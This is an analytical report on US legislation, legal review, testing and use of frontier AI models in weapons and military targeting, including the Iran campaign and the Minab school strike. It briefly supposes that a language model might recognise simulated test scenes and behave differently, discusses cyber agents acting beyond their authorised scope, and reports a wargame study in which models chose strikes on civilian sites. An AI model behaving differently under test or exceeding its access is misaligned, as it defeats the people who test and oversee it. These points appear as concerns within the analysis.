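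Her bill would also require written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before the Pentagon deploys AI for "high-consequence" uses, including software that recommends targets for lethal operations. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment in each category.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 8 June. It stays closer to the directive and keeps the same two senior reviews. It applies to weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets, but exempts software whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. The bill would require a new review when a weapon's algorithms "materially differ" from the approved ones, which is hardly clearer than the directive's wording. It does solve a problem that the Pentagon's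 contracts leave open. It refers to the department's ethical principles for AI as they stood on 1 January 2025, so Hegseth's later redefinition of "Responsible AI" would not change its requirements.

| | Senate committee text | Gillibrand bill | Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive autonomous weapons | Lawful with supervision, testing and senior review | Banned unless Congress approves the system by name, for three years at a time | Lawful after two senior reviews |
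| The drone that loses its radio link | Depends on what supervision means | Needs a joint resolution of Congress | May not choose a launcher that no operator had selected |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide on launch or detonation | AI may not select targets or execute a launch | A human must stay in the chain of decisions that informs and executes the president's orders |
| Data about Americans | Less specific than the Democratic senators' separate bills | No AI tracking, profiling or risk scores for people in the US, with exceptions | No AI location tracking without legal authority; limits on buying personal data |
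| Suppliers of frontier models | A section on insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance | Must report security incidents and worrying behaviour | No reporting duty |

Gillibrand's near-ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to defend in wartime. The Pentagon could put its justification in a classified annex, but the resolution would have to name the weapon and its mission, so an enemy would know what to prepare for. The committee could have adopted her rules on reporting and on targeting software without the ban.

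The committee's text also leaves out the nuclear targeting ban in Gillibrand's bill. It would let a model rank the sites to strike and present the president with three options, as long as a person decided to launch. A president with minutes to decide might do little more than choose from the list. But Gillibrand's ban on using AI "for the selection of targets" might also stop planners from using it to sort satellite images years before any crisis. A narrower rule could prohibit AI from proposing targets during a crisis without restricting its use in peacetime planning.

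The gap on surveillance also affects contracts. If Congress forbade using AI to profile Americans, that use would fall outside every "any lawful use" clause without any negotiation. A supplier whose model refused the task could then say the task was unlawful. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's protections are less specific than those proposed by other Democratic senators, including Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, Gillibrand, Schiff and Kelly.

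Schiff's bill bars surveillance by "intent, purpose, or outcome". That would close the loophole in OpenAI's contract, which forbids only intentional surveillance of Americans. But his list of exceptions, which resembles the directive's, exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the surveillance rules as well as the weapons rules. An AI agent that searches purchased location data is arguably such a system, so on a literal reading the bill might exempt the software it is meant to restrain, though Schiff could fix this with one sentence.

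### Six months without a Senate vote on the text

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A Senate vote on 14 July to begin considering S. 4784 failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists one more step on the motion to proceed, on 27 July, but the Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November.

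*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds that the House bill is friendlier to industry, while the Senate bill asks the Pentagon for more reports and restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Field thinks both chambers want to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig names two unresolved differences, the Senate's command for autonomous systems and its limits on share buybacks by contractors, but does not mention the human-judgment rules. That omission is weak evidence that the chambers agree on the rules, because the firm writes for contractors. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put "robust guardrails" into the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

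Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, and Adam Smith of Washington its House counterpart. Staff of the two committees are negotiating a compromise for the outgoing Congress to pass. If they fail, both bills expire on 3 January 2027. The main obstacles, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), are total defence spending and renewed military action against Iran, which have little to do with AI. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Senate committee, expects the defence bill and defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and the White House has asked for exemptions in another stopgap, which suggests a full settlement may not come by then.

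As of early December, no compromise text appeared to be public, so it is unknown whether the limits on autonomous weapons will survive. The general sentence on human judgment has the best chance, because it repeats Pentagon policy and the Senate committee's Republicans have already accepted it. The detailed requirements on supervision and record-keeping would demand more of the Pentagon and are easier to drop in negotiations.

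Congress could still take up the idea after expiry. Reed, whose bill supplied most of the text, would probably lead the Senate's work on the 2028 version, and he might spell out the surveillance rules he left vague in 2026. Congress would lose about a year, and a future president could still veto a stronger bill.

Even if the limits became law, Congress would have to enforce them, since statutes on how a department designs its weapons rarely let injured civilians sue. Congress usually does this by restricting funds. Two sections of S. 4784 already limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael's post, and Congress could attach similar conditions to the AI rules. Smith has also promised more public testimony from senior officials and scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts, neither of which requires a new law.

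### A command by memorandum

The Senate committee was the first to propose a new drone command. Section 917 of its June bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review. On 30 September Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and signed a memorandum creating Project Agincourt to prepare it. The next day the Army issued guidance for carrying out the project. By December the project had a chief executive, Owen West, and a mission statement, but section 917 had not reached the Senate floor.

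Project Agincourt also includes a plan for buying weapons, which Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition". It would bring robotics companies together with military units and move decisions and money closer to the front. In a letter of 19 October reported by MeriTalk, West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, say the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity. Regional commanders could choose different mixes of systems, so forces in the Pacific would not have to buy the same drones as forces in Europe.

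This approach has an advantage for AI, because a model's performance in the field is better evidence than a supplier's benchmark. But if a new version selects the wrong targets, that should be discovered before combat, and Directive 3000.09 requires testing and senior approval before a weapon reaches the field. The approach can be compatible with the directive if combat results decide only which approved weapons to expand. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing.

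The president can probably set up a new unified combatant command without a new statute, although Vincent writes that it needs one. National Law Review says that existing law, 10 U.S.C. § 161, allows this if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and Trump re-established Space Command that way in 2019. Congress would still have a role, because the Senate must confirm the four-star commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants, modelled on Special Operations Command, may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the bill looks doubtful, citing signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee. West and Strasiser plan to discuss the new powers with Congress by 31 December, according to their November memo.

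If Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, but he cannot hand out money that Congress has not provided. The temporary funding law generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes. According to Legal 500, the administration placed all or part of $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance initiative in a separate $350 billion request, which needs a special budget bill. Greenberg Traurig notes that the House budget resolution allows the armed services committee only $60 billion through such a bill. Senate Republicans have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the request into the ordinary spending bill, but Congress has not passed that either.

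The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander for the new command by 7 January, four days after Democrats take over the Senate. The nominee would normally testify under oath before the Armed Services Committee, where Reed could ask whether the command will follow the limits in his bill, even if Congress has not enacted them by then.

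## Legal review and testing of weapons that contain a frontier model

Before the Pentagon fields a weapon, lawyers decide whether it is lawful and testers find out whether it works. Both rely on evidence about one particular design. For a missile, that evidence stays valid for years, but the supplier of a frontier model may within months replace the version they examined.

### Who reviews weapons, and what they ask

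A state that has joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons under Article 36. According to *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the state must determine whether using the weapon, means or method would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty starts at the research stage, continues through prototypes and covers off-the-shelf purchases (ICRC, 2016). It falls on the state, not the manufacturer, so a ministry that buys a finished product cannot rely on the seller's assurance alone.

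Reviewers first ask whether a treaty or customary law bans the weapon outright, as with poison gas. If not, they ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. According to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), the ICRC adds the Martens Clause, which applies "principles of humanity" to cases that treaties don't cover. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the question about aiming matters most. Reviewers consider the use the state intends or expects, since any rifle can kill a civilian if misused.

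The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before states adopted Article 36. Lawyers in the armed service that wants the weapon normally conduct the reviews, including the two that Directive 3000.09 requires for an autonomous weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 also binds non-parties as customary law, a question that *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines. If it does not, the American duty to review rests on American policy, which the Pentagon can change.

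Few governments are known to do these reviews. The count was nine in 2006. In 2016 the ICRC put it at between 15 and 20 of the 174 parties, though its examples include the United States, which is not a party. The Strategist still gave fewer than 20 in 2019, with only Australia and New Zealand on record in the Asia–Pacific region. These figures are old, and they are minimums because a government can review weapons without announcing it. In a 2017 report the ICRC described progress on reviews as slow. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries that answered a questionnaire. Most other governments that could buy a frontier model have no known procedure.

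### Whether a language model is a weapon

A chatbot that drafts letters does not need a weapons review, but it is harder to tell whether a model used closer to an attack does, because Article 36 does not define a weapon. The ICRC's 2006 guide offers no general definition either, only the phrase "weapons of all types", as Dienelt (2018) points out in *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament*.

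A model on board a drone that chooses which air-defence launcher to attack is part of a weapon. Lawyers who reviewed only the airframe and warhead would miss the component that determines whether the drone can distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

A model that recommends targets to an officer is harder to classify. Armies do not conduct weapons reviews of maps, binoculars or intelligence analysts, and a recommendation injures nobody until a person acts on it. But Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, so a review extends to how a force fights. A headquarters that goes from examining ten targets a day to approving several hundred drafted by a model has changed how it fights, even if its forces drop the same bombs.

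The broader reading fits the treaty better, because "method" would otherwise add little to "weapon". Under that reading, the review covers the procedure in which the model is used, including the model itself, the instructions it receives, the data it searches and the time an officer has to check each answer. One model could then need a separate review for each of several procedures, while a copy used in the pay office would need none.

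The treaty also applies when a state "adopts" a method of warfare, which matters for general-purpose software. If a ministry buys Claude for paperwork and later lets a targeting cell use it, the ministry has arguably adopted a new method of warfare even though it has acquired nothing new. In practice, a review usually starts because someone is buying or developing a weapon, so an officer who finds a new use for software the unit already has does not prompt one. The law of war still governs any attack that follows, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* confirms, but no lawyer has reviewed the new use beforehand.

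### Models that can attack computer networks

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, but Article 36 does not, and the US Air Force has required legal reviews of them since 2011. Whether cyber capabilities need legal review is a practical question for frontier models, since even Anthropic's usage policy for national security work allowed offensive cyber operations.

If a model finds a flaw in a power station's control software and writes a program that wrecks the turbine, an army that intends to use the program in war should review it like any other means of warfare. The model itself is more like the factory that makes a weapon. Reviewing every model that can write such code would mean reviewing tools that civilian programmers use every day, and it would not help a lawyer assess the attack on the turbine.

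That comparison no longer holds when the army connects the model to a network and lets it act. If an agent looks for flaws, writes the attack and launches it without anyone approving the steps, a lawyer has no finished program to examine beforehand. The lawyer can review only which networks the agent may enter, whether it may alter data or only read it, how long it may run and who can stop it.

Espionage makes it harder to decide when a review is needed. Lawyers would not normally treat a program that copies files as a weapon, because it damages nothing. But an agent sent to copy files may also be able to delete them, and the two operations may differ by only one sentence in its instructions. Connecting a model with strong cyber skills to an enemy's network should therefore trigger a review, though the skills alone should not. The review should cover everything the agent could do with its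 access. Denying the agent's account permission to delete files is a much more reliable limit than instructing the agent not to delete them.

### When an update needs a new review

According to an ICRC fact sheet, Article 36 also covers weapons that a state modifies after an initial review. The Strategist describes the ICRC's position as covering only modifications that affect how the weapon is used.

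An engineer can usually tell whether a hardware change, such as new paint or a larger warhead, affects how a weapon is used. Inspecting new model weights does not reveal this, because the file may have the same size and format as the old one and run in the same software. The Vals test found a change in target marking between two versions of Claude that nobody could have detected from the files. A lawyer cannot say whether an update affects use until somebody has tested it, so the sensible default is to presume that a new review is due unless tests show otherwise. The directive's rule on substantial changes has the same weakness.

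A unit can change what the model does as much as the supplier can with new weights, by rewriting the model's instructions, adding documents for it to consult or connecting it to another program. The legal approval therefore has to describe the whole configuration, including the instructions, and not just name a model such as "Claude Opus 5.5".

The guidance has moved slowly for such a fast-changing subject. The ICRC's guide dates from January 2006. In 2017 the ICRC referred to a forthcoming update, and in 2019 The Strategist reported that it was still under way.

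### How many trials a version needs

Neither Article 36 nor the directive sets a tolerable error rate. Suppose the Army decides that the launcher-hunting drone may pick a wrong target no more than once in 1,000 attacks, and wants 95 percent confidence that the drone meets this standard.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The Army wants a drone that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 to have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing every trial. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which rounds up to 2,995 trials without a failure. The common statistical shortcut, three divided by the failure rate, gives 3,000.

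If each new version is reviewed and tested from scratch, the amount of work per year depends on how often versions change. Models stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capability index for a median of seven weeks. Hegseth's "AI Model Parity" requirement sets a target of 30 days.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials per version | Trials a year if the model changes every 7 weeks | Trials a year if it changes every 30 days |
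|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 2,200 | about 3,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 22,000 | about 36,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 223,000 | about 364,000 |

The seven-week column overstates the number of trials, because the Army would not change supplier each time another company took the lead. With two updates a year, the middle row falls to about 6,000 trials a year. But the table also understates the number needed, because it assumes that no trial fails. If one does, the Army needs about 4,740 trials to reach the same conclusion. Even a model with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the permitted rate, would complete 2,995 trials without an error only about 37 percent of the time.

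Many of these trials would be cheap, because a computer can show a model 3,000 recorded scenes in a few hours. Flying 3,000 drones at mock launchers would cost far more, so the Army would have to do most of the work in simulation and use a small number of flights to check that the simulation resembles the real thing.

### Why the calculation flatters a frontier model

The formula treats every trial as independent. Suppose the 3,000 scenes come from 30 flights, with 100 frames from each. Frames from one flight share the same light, terrain and camera, so a model that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the others. If results within a flight have a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 frames carry about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the Army has ruled out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 90. Meeting the original standard would take many more flights, because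 extra frames from the same flights would add little information.

Errors are not independent in the field either. Ten drones running the same weights will tend to make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas ten human gunners make different ones. A low average error rate can therefore hide a small chance of many errors at once.

The calculation also assumes that test conditions match battlefield conditions. A model might pick the wrong target in 1 of 2,000 clear scenes and in 1 of 20 smoky ones. If 1 percent of the test scenes contain smoke, its overall error rate is just under 1 in 1,000 and it meets the standard. On a battlefield where a fifth of the scenes contain smoke, the same model errs about once in 100 attacks. The enemy can raise the error rate further by making more smoke. If the developer has published the weights, an opponent can take its time searching for a paint scheme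 or decoy that fools the model. Testers can partly address these problems by setting a separate standard for each condition and by hiring people to attack the model, but nobody can list every condition for a model that accepts free text and any image.

Another concern is that a language model, unlike an image classifier, might detect from its instructions, the file names or the style of a scene that the scene is simulated, and behave differently. If so, no number of simulated trials would establish how it behaves in combat.

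Testers who score only whether a cyber agent completed its task will pass one that also entered a network without permission. A test for a frontier model should log every action and count any step outside the authorised scope as a failure, whatever the result. Senator Gillibrand's bill would make suppliers report unauthorised autonomous action, but those reports would come after the action had occurred.

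There is little public evidence on error rates in tasks like these. The Vals percentages measure how often a model marked a target, not whether it marked the right one, so they cannot go into the formula. They do show which changes testers will notice. A jump as large as Claude's would be obvious after a handful of images. A rise in wrong targets from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500 would be just as serious for a weapon, but a quick check would probably miss it, because 300 trials at the higher rate would produce no errors about 55 percent of the time.

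Engineers can reduce the testing burden by adding a separate check, such as a rule that the drone may not attack outside a marked area or a second sensor that must confirm the radar dish. If the check stops nine out of ten wrong choices, the model needs to meet a standard of only 1 in 100, which 299 trials without an error are enough to show. The Army must still show that the check works, which takes 29 successes in a row on wrong choices. At an error rate of 1 in 100, the model would take about 2,900 runs to make 29 natural mistakes, so testers would have to insert mistakes, which may not resemble the real ones. The check and the model must also fail for different reasons, or the check will miss the model's mistakes. Still, test results for a fixed check that the supplier cannot update continue to apply when the model changes, which makes such a check one of the better ways to handle frequent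 updates.

### What the Pentagon's software instruction adds

The strongest evidence that testing rules can adapt is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It requires every part of the Pentagon to assess the risks of each "AI-enabled capability" in its particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, verify that the software meets them before deployment, and monitor them continuously while it operates. These duties apply to each use rather than to the product, which suits a general-purpose model well. Making approval depend on continuing to meet the benchmarks also suits a product that keeps changing.

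The instruction also requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Taken literally, that phrase covers a model that helped to write a drone's flight software but not one that steers the drone. The requirement's stated purpose, the "traceability of AI-driven components", supports a wider reading. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* reports that an earlier draft called the record an "AI Bill of Materials", a term that would more naturally cover the models inside a product.

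A different paragraph may cover weapons. It requires every third-party component, including commercial products, to be listed in the software bill of materials for the system that contains it. A model installed on a drone should count as a component, but a model that a targeting cell consults over a classified cloud is a service and may not. This matters after an accident, when investigators need to know which version of the model produced the output.

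The instruction excludes software that the Pentagon develops with its budgets for research through prototyping, until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. The 2025 agreements with the four frontier developers were for prototypes, but the armed forces were already using Claude in operations, so this kind of exclusion would not have exempted a similar system for long.

The instruction gives testers a way to keep up, although none of its sections covers legal review. Testers are to plan early, work inside the process that builds and releases the software, and accept automated results and data from live use as evidence if these are realistic enough. Lawyers could build on this by stating in a legal review the test results on which it depends, such as a maximum rate of wrong targets in smoke. The review could then remain valid for each new version that reproduces those results,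 and a version outside the limits would go back to the lawyer. No armed force appears to have published such a procedure. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) uses scenarios to assess whether the Pentagon's software buying process suits AI, whose data and models keep changing, but it does not offer a method of legal review.

The weak point of any such scheme is who sets the benchmark. Under the instruction, the part of the Pentagon that wants the software also defines what counts as satisfactory. An independent tester has to check whether the benchmark is demanding and whether the test scenes resemble the battlefield.

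### The office that checks the tests

Congress created an independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam. The director oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapons programme normally cannot go into full production until it has completed operational testing.

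In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the director's office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions that month, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), citing the same audit, puts the starting figure at 126. By January the cyber assessment team had nine of its ten positions back, while the land warfare team, which would assess an Army drone, had five of its former 19. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (2026) notes that some of the dropped programmes had finished testing or been cancelled.

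The Pentagon wants further cuts. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), part of its budget request for 2027, requests $112.4 million for operational testing, two-thirds less than the $336.1 million enacted for 2026. For 2026, Congress provided about $18 million more than the White House had requested and voiced concern about the staff cuts, according to ArcaMax. It also passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the director of operational testing to carry out his duties. It has not yet settled the 2027 figure.

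Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His case for accepting less testing has some merit, because a soldier waiting three years for a drone is in danger too. Automation could also let a smaller testing office do more, and GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But automated testing of AI needs people who can judge whether the tests are realistic, and the remaining staff told GAO they were covering fields they did not know. They believed this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO identified that risk but did not confirm a case in which it had happened.

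Frontier models are likely to fall outside the programmes the office must oversee. The testing statutes were written around major programmes, and GAO suggests Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of faster routes and classified programmes. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one such route, the "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and fielding, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this oversight. Some of the office's staff fear that the services will choose the route to avoid testing. A general-purpose model that the Pentagon buys through a prototype agreement and later connects to a weapon could easily never appear on the director's oversight list.

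The public can also see less of what the office finds. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the director's unclassified annual reports from the public website, and readers now need a Pentagon access card. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The worry is plausible, since a model can combine scattered details from decades of reports far faster than an analyst can. But it does not justify withdrawing everything, because the office could have removed the sensitive details and left its overall findings public. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth in August to restore the reports. If the Pentagon does not, Congress will still receive the director's assessments, but outside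 engineers will find it much harder to check whether a weapon was tested with the same version of its frontier model that was used in war.

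## Models that recommend targets but do not fire

As far as the public record shows, armed forces at war use frontier models to help staff find and choose targets, and people still order the strikes. Such software is a decision-support system, which analyses information and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. It falls outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on who selects the target. Under that definition, a person who approves a recommendation has selected the target, however little thought they gave it. If an officer approves every recommendation, the strikes will be much the same as if the model had fired by itself, yet the software never goes to the senior officials who must approve autonomous weapons.

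Humanitarian law has no such threshold. Its duty of precaution falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That covers both the officer who approves a target and the commander who decides how many targets the officer must review in an hour. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use these tools and that well-designed ones may reduce harm to civilians, but it insists that they must support human decisions, not replace them.

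### Gaza, Ukraine and Iraq

The best-known cases involve machine learning built for a single task. In Gaza, Israel used a platform called the Gospel to propose targets and a tool called Lavender to pick out people with apparent links to Hamas. At one stage Lavender listed 37,000 potential targets, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). An unnamed Israeli intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". In April 2024 the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently, but outsiders cannot check its account or the source's.

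In 2022 the United States gave Ukrainian forces a basic version of Project Maven to help them find Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Snow, foliage and decoys caused it to make errors. Pentagon figures from 2024, reproduced by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, they put Maven's accuracy below 30 percent. These figures measure how well the software recognises objects in imagery, which is only one step in choosing a target.

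The clearest official confirmation that AI has helped find targets concerns American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that computer vision had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted responsibility for his death. When Airwars asked whether AI was used in that strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it was, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described.

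### What Claude added in Iran

The best-documented use of a general-purpose model in targeting is in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The armed forces used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which also includes other kinds of software. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite feeds. A separate algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or missiles that could hit each target. The language model lets staff question the data in ordinary English, finds patterns across thousands of detections and helps draft courses of action, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. An anonymous official says computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. CSIS cites no error rates alongside these figures.

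Reports conflict on Claude's role. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as a sophisticated interface added to a system that could already generate targets. The Washington Post's account of Maven's role relies on three unnamed people, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* shows. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said on the record that AI tools process data in seconds and that people decide what to strike and when. If Defense One is right, a rule covering only general-purpose models would not apply to the software that proposes most of the targets.

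American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to White House figures cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*; other counts run to 175. The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but it was walled off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the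 Minab school strike*. The database still listed the site as a military facility.

Pentagon investigators reportedly blamed outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and over-reliance on AI. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were at fault because they had maintained the data that Maven relied on. Both explanations can be true. Nothing published shows that Claude or any other model picked the school independently of the bad record.

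### How models choose targets in simulated wars

In the Iranian case the system received a wrong label, but a model might also recommend an unlawful target that is correctly labelled. Drinkall (2025) tested this in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulated air war, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 wars, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

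One of Drinkall's measures counts strikes on civilian sites (a "red line"), and another counts strikes on dual-use sites (a legal "grey zone", since such strikes may be lawful). The other two use past attacks of the same type to estimate civilian deaths per strike, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. One averages the estimates for all the civilian and dual-use strikes, and the other takes the worst strike in each war.

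| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per war | 1.50 | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Wars with at least one civilian strike | about a third | about a sixth | about two-thirds |
| Dual-use strikes per war | 16.83 | 14.77 | 17.43 |
| Estimated deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 24.9 |
| Estimated deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 37.4 |

All three models chose strikes on civilian sites, and the strikes they chose became deadlier as the wars went on. Only Llama and Gemini differed significantly from each other in the number of civilian strikes. The region did not significantly affect that number, and the models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes.

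The absolute rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave in a real headquarters. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human group for comparison. A war contained at most 252 actions, so even Llama's civilian strikes were about 1.4 percent of the possible total. The models could also see that the refugee camp was a refugee camp, so the test measures willingness to hit a known civilian site, while Minab was a failure of knowledge. The test's more durable finding is that when a ministry chooses between suppliers' models, it also chooses how much legal risk its staff will have to catch.

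Drinkall summarises earlier studies with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues (2024), whose simulation he adapted, found that models differ in how readily they escalate a crisis. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with national security experts and found that models differed from the humans in how aggressively they acted and how ready they were to use autonomous weapons. Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and counted how often they refused. Drinkall objects that a model that refuses such an order may still drift towards harmful choices over many turns.

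All of these studies used models that their developers have since replaced. The jump in Claude's target marking in the Vals test is a good reason not to apply the studies' results to current models.

### Why a human check can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's conclusion and discount evidence against it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the label despite contrary data. The Navy's investigation, however, found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. People under pressure can misread a machine's correct data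 as well as trust its mistakes, and a tired officer reviewing a long list of recommended targets could make either error.

Language models' fluent writing may make this worse. A paragraph that cites three sources and ends with a legal justification looks like a colleague's work, while a yellow box on a blurred image is obviously a software estimate. Drinkall worries that this fluency will persuade officers to accept recommendations without testing them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armies may come to treat probabilities as a substitute for legal judgment. Both concerns are plausible, but they are extrapolated from older machines and civilian research. No published trial appears to measure how often officers overrule a frontier model's target list, so people outside the armed forces cannot tell how large the effect is.

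Producing more targets can lead to more mistaken strikes even if officers are no less sceptical than before. Suppose a staff produced ten targets a day, one of them wrong, and caught half of its errors. It would make a mistaken strike every other day on average. With a tool that produced 100 targets a day, and the same rates of making and catching errors, it would make five a day.

### One hundred targets, two minutes each

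An officer who spends two minutes on each of 100 candidate targets ranked by a model will need three hours and 20 minutes without a break. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, the same list would take about 33 minutes. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the agency that managed part of Maven, said in 2025 that Maven could support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared the work at that rate, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

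Candidate 37 is a building. The model calls it a naval barracks, cites a database entry and drafts a legal paragraph. To meet the duty of precaution, the officer has to establish several things:

- The building is a military objective now. The officer needs recent evidence from a source other than the one the model used. If both rely on the same old entry, the officer has only confirmed that the model can read.
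- How many civilians the strike would probably harm, and whether a smaller weapon or a different hour would harm fewer.
- That this harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Whether another target offers a similar advantage with less danger to civilians. The First Additional Protocol requires the attacker to choose that one, but a list ranked by strategic importance does not show which it is.

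Under the Protocol, an officer who doubts whether a place such as a school is in military use must presume that it is not. The officer must also cancel the strike if new information shows, before the weapon arrives, that it would be unlawful. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, an article on decision-support systems, argues that attackers must take every precaution they can before and while they weigh civilian harm against military advantage. On that view, a model's estimate of civilian deaths cannot make up for a failure to verify the target.

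Two minutes may be enough if other people have already done this work. Defense One describes a process in which intelligence staff build the target database and lists of protected sites, a specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander. An officer at the end of that process can check the date of the imagery, read the lawyer's advice and approve. But if software has compressed those steps, the officer's two minutes may be the only human attention the target gets, and that would not meet the duty for most buildings.

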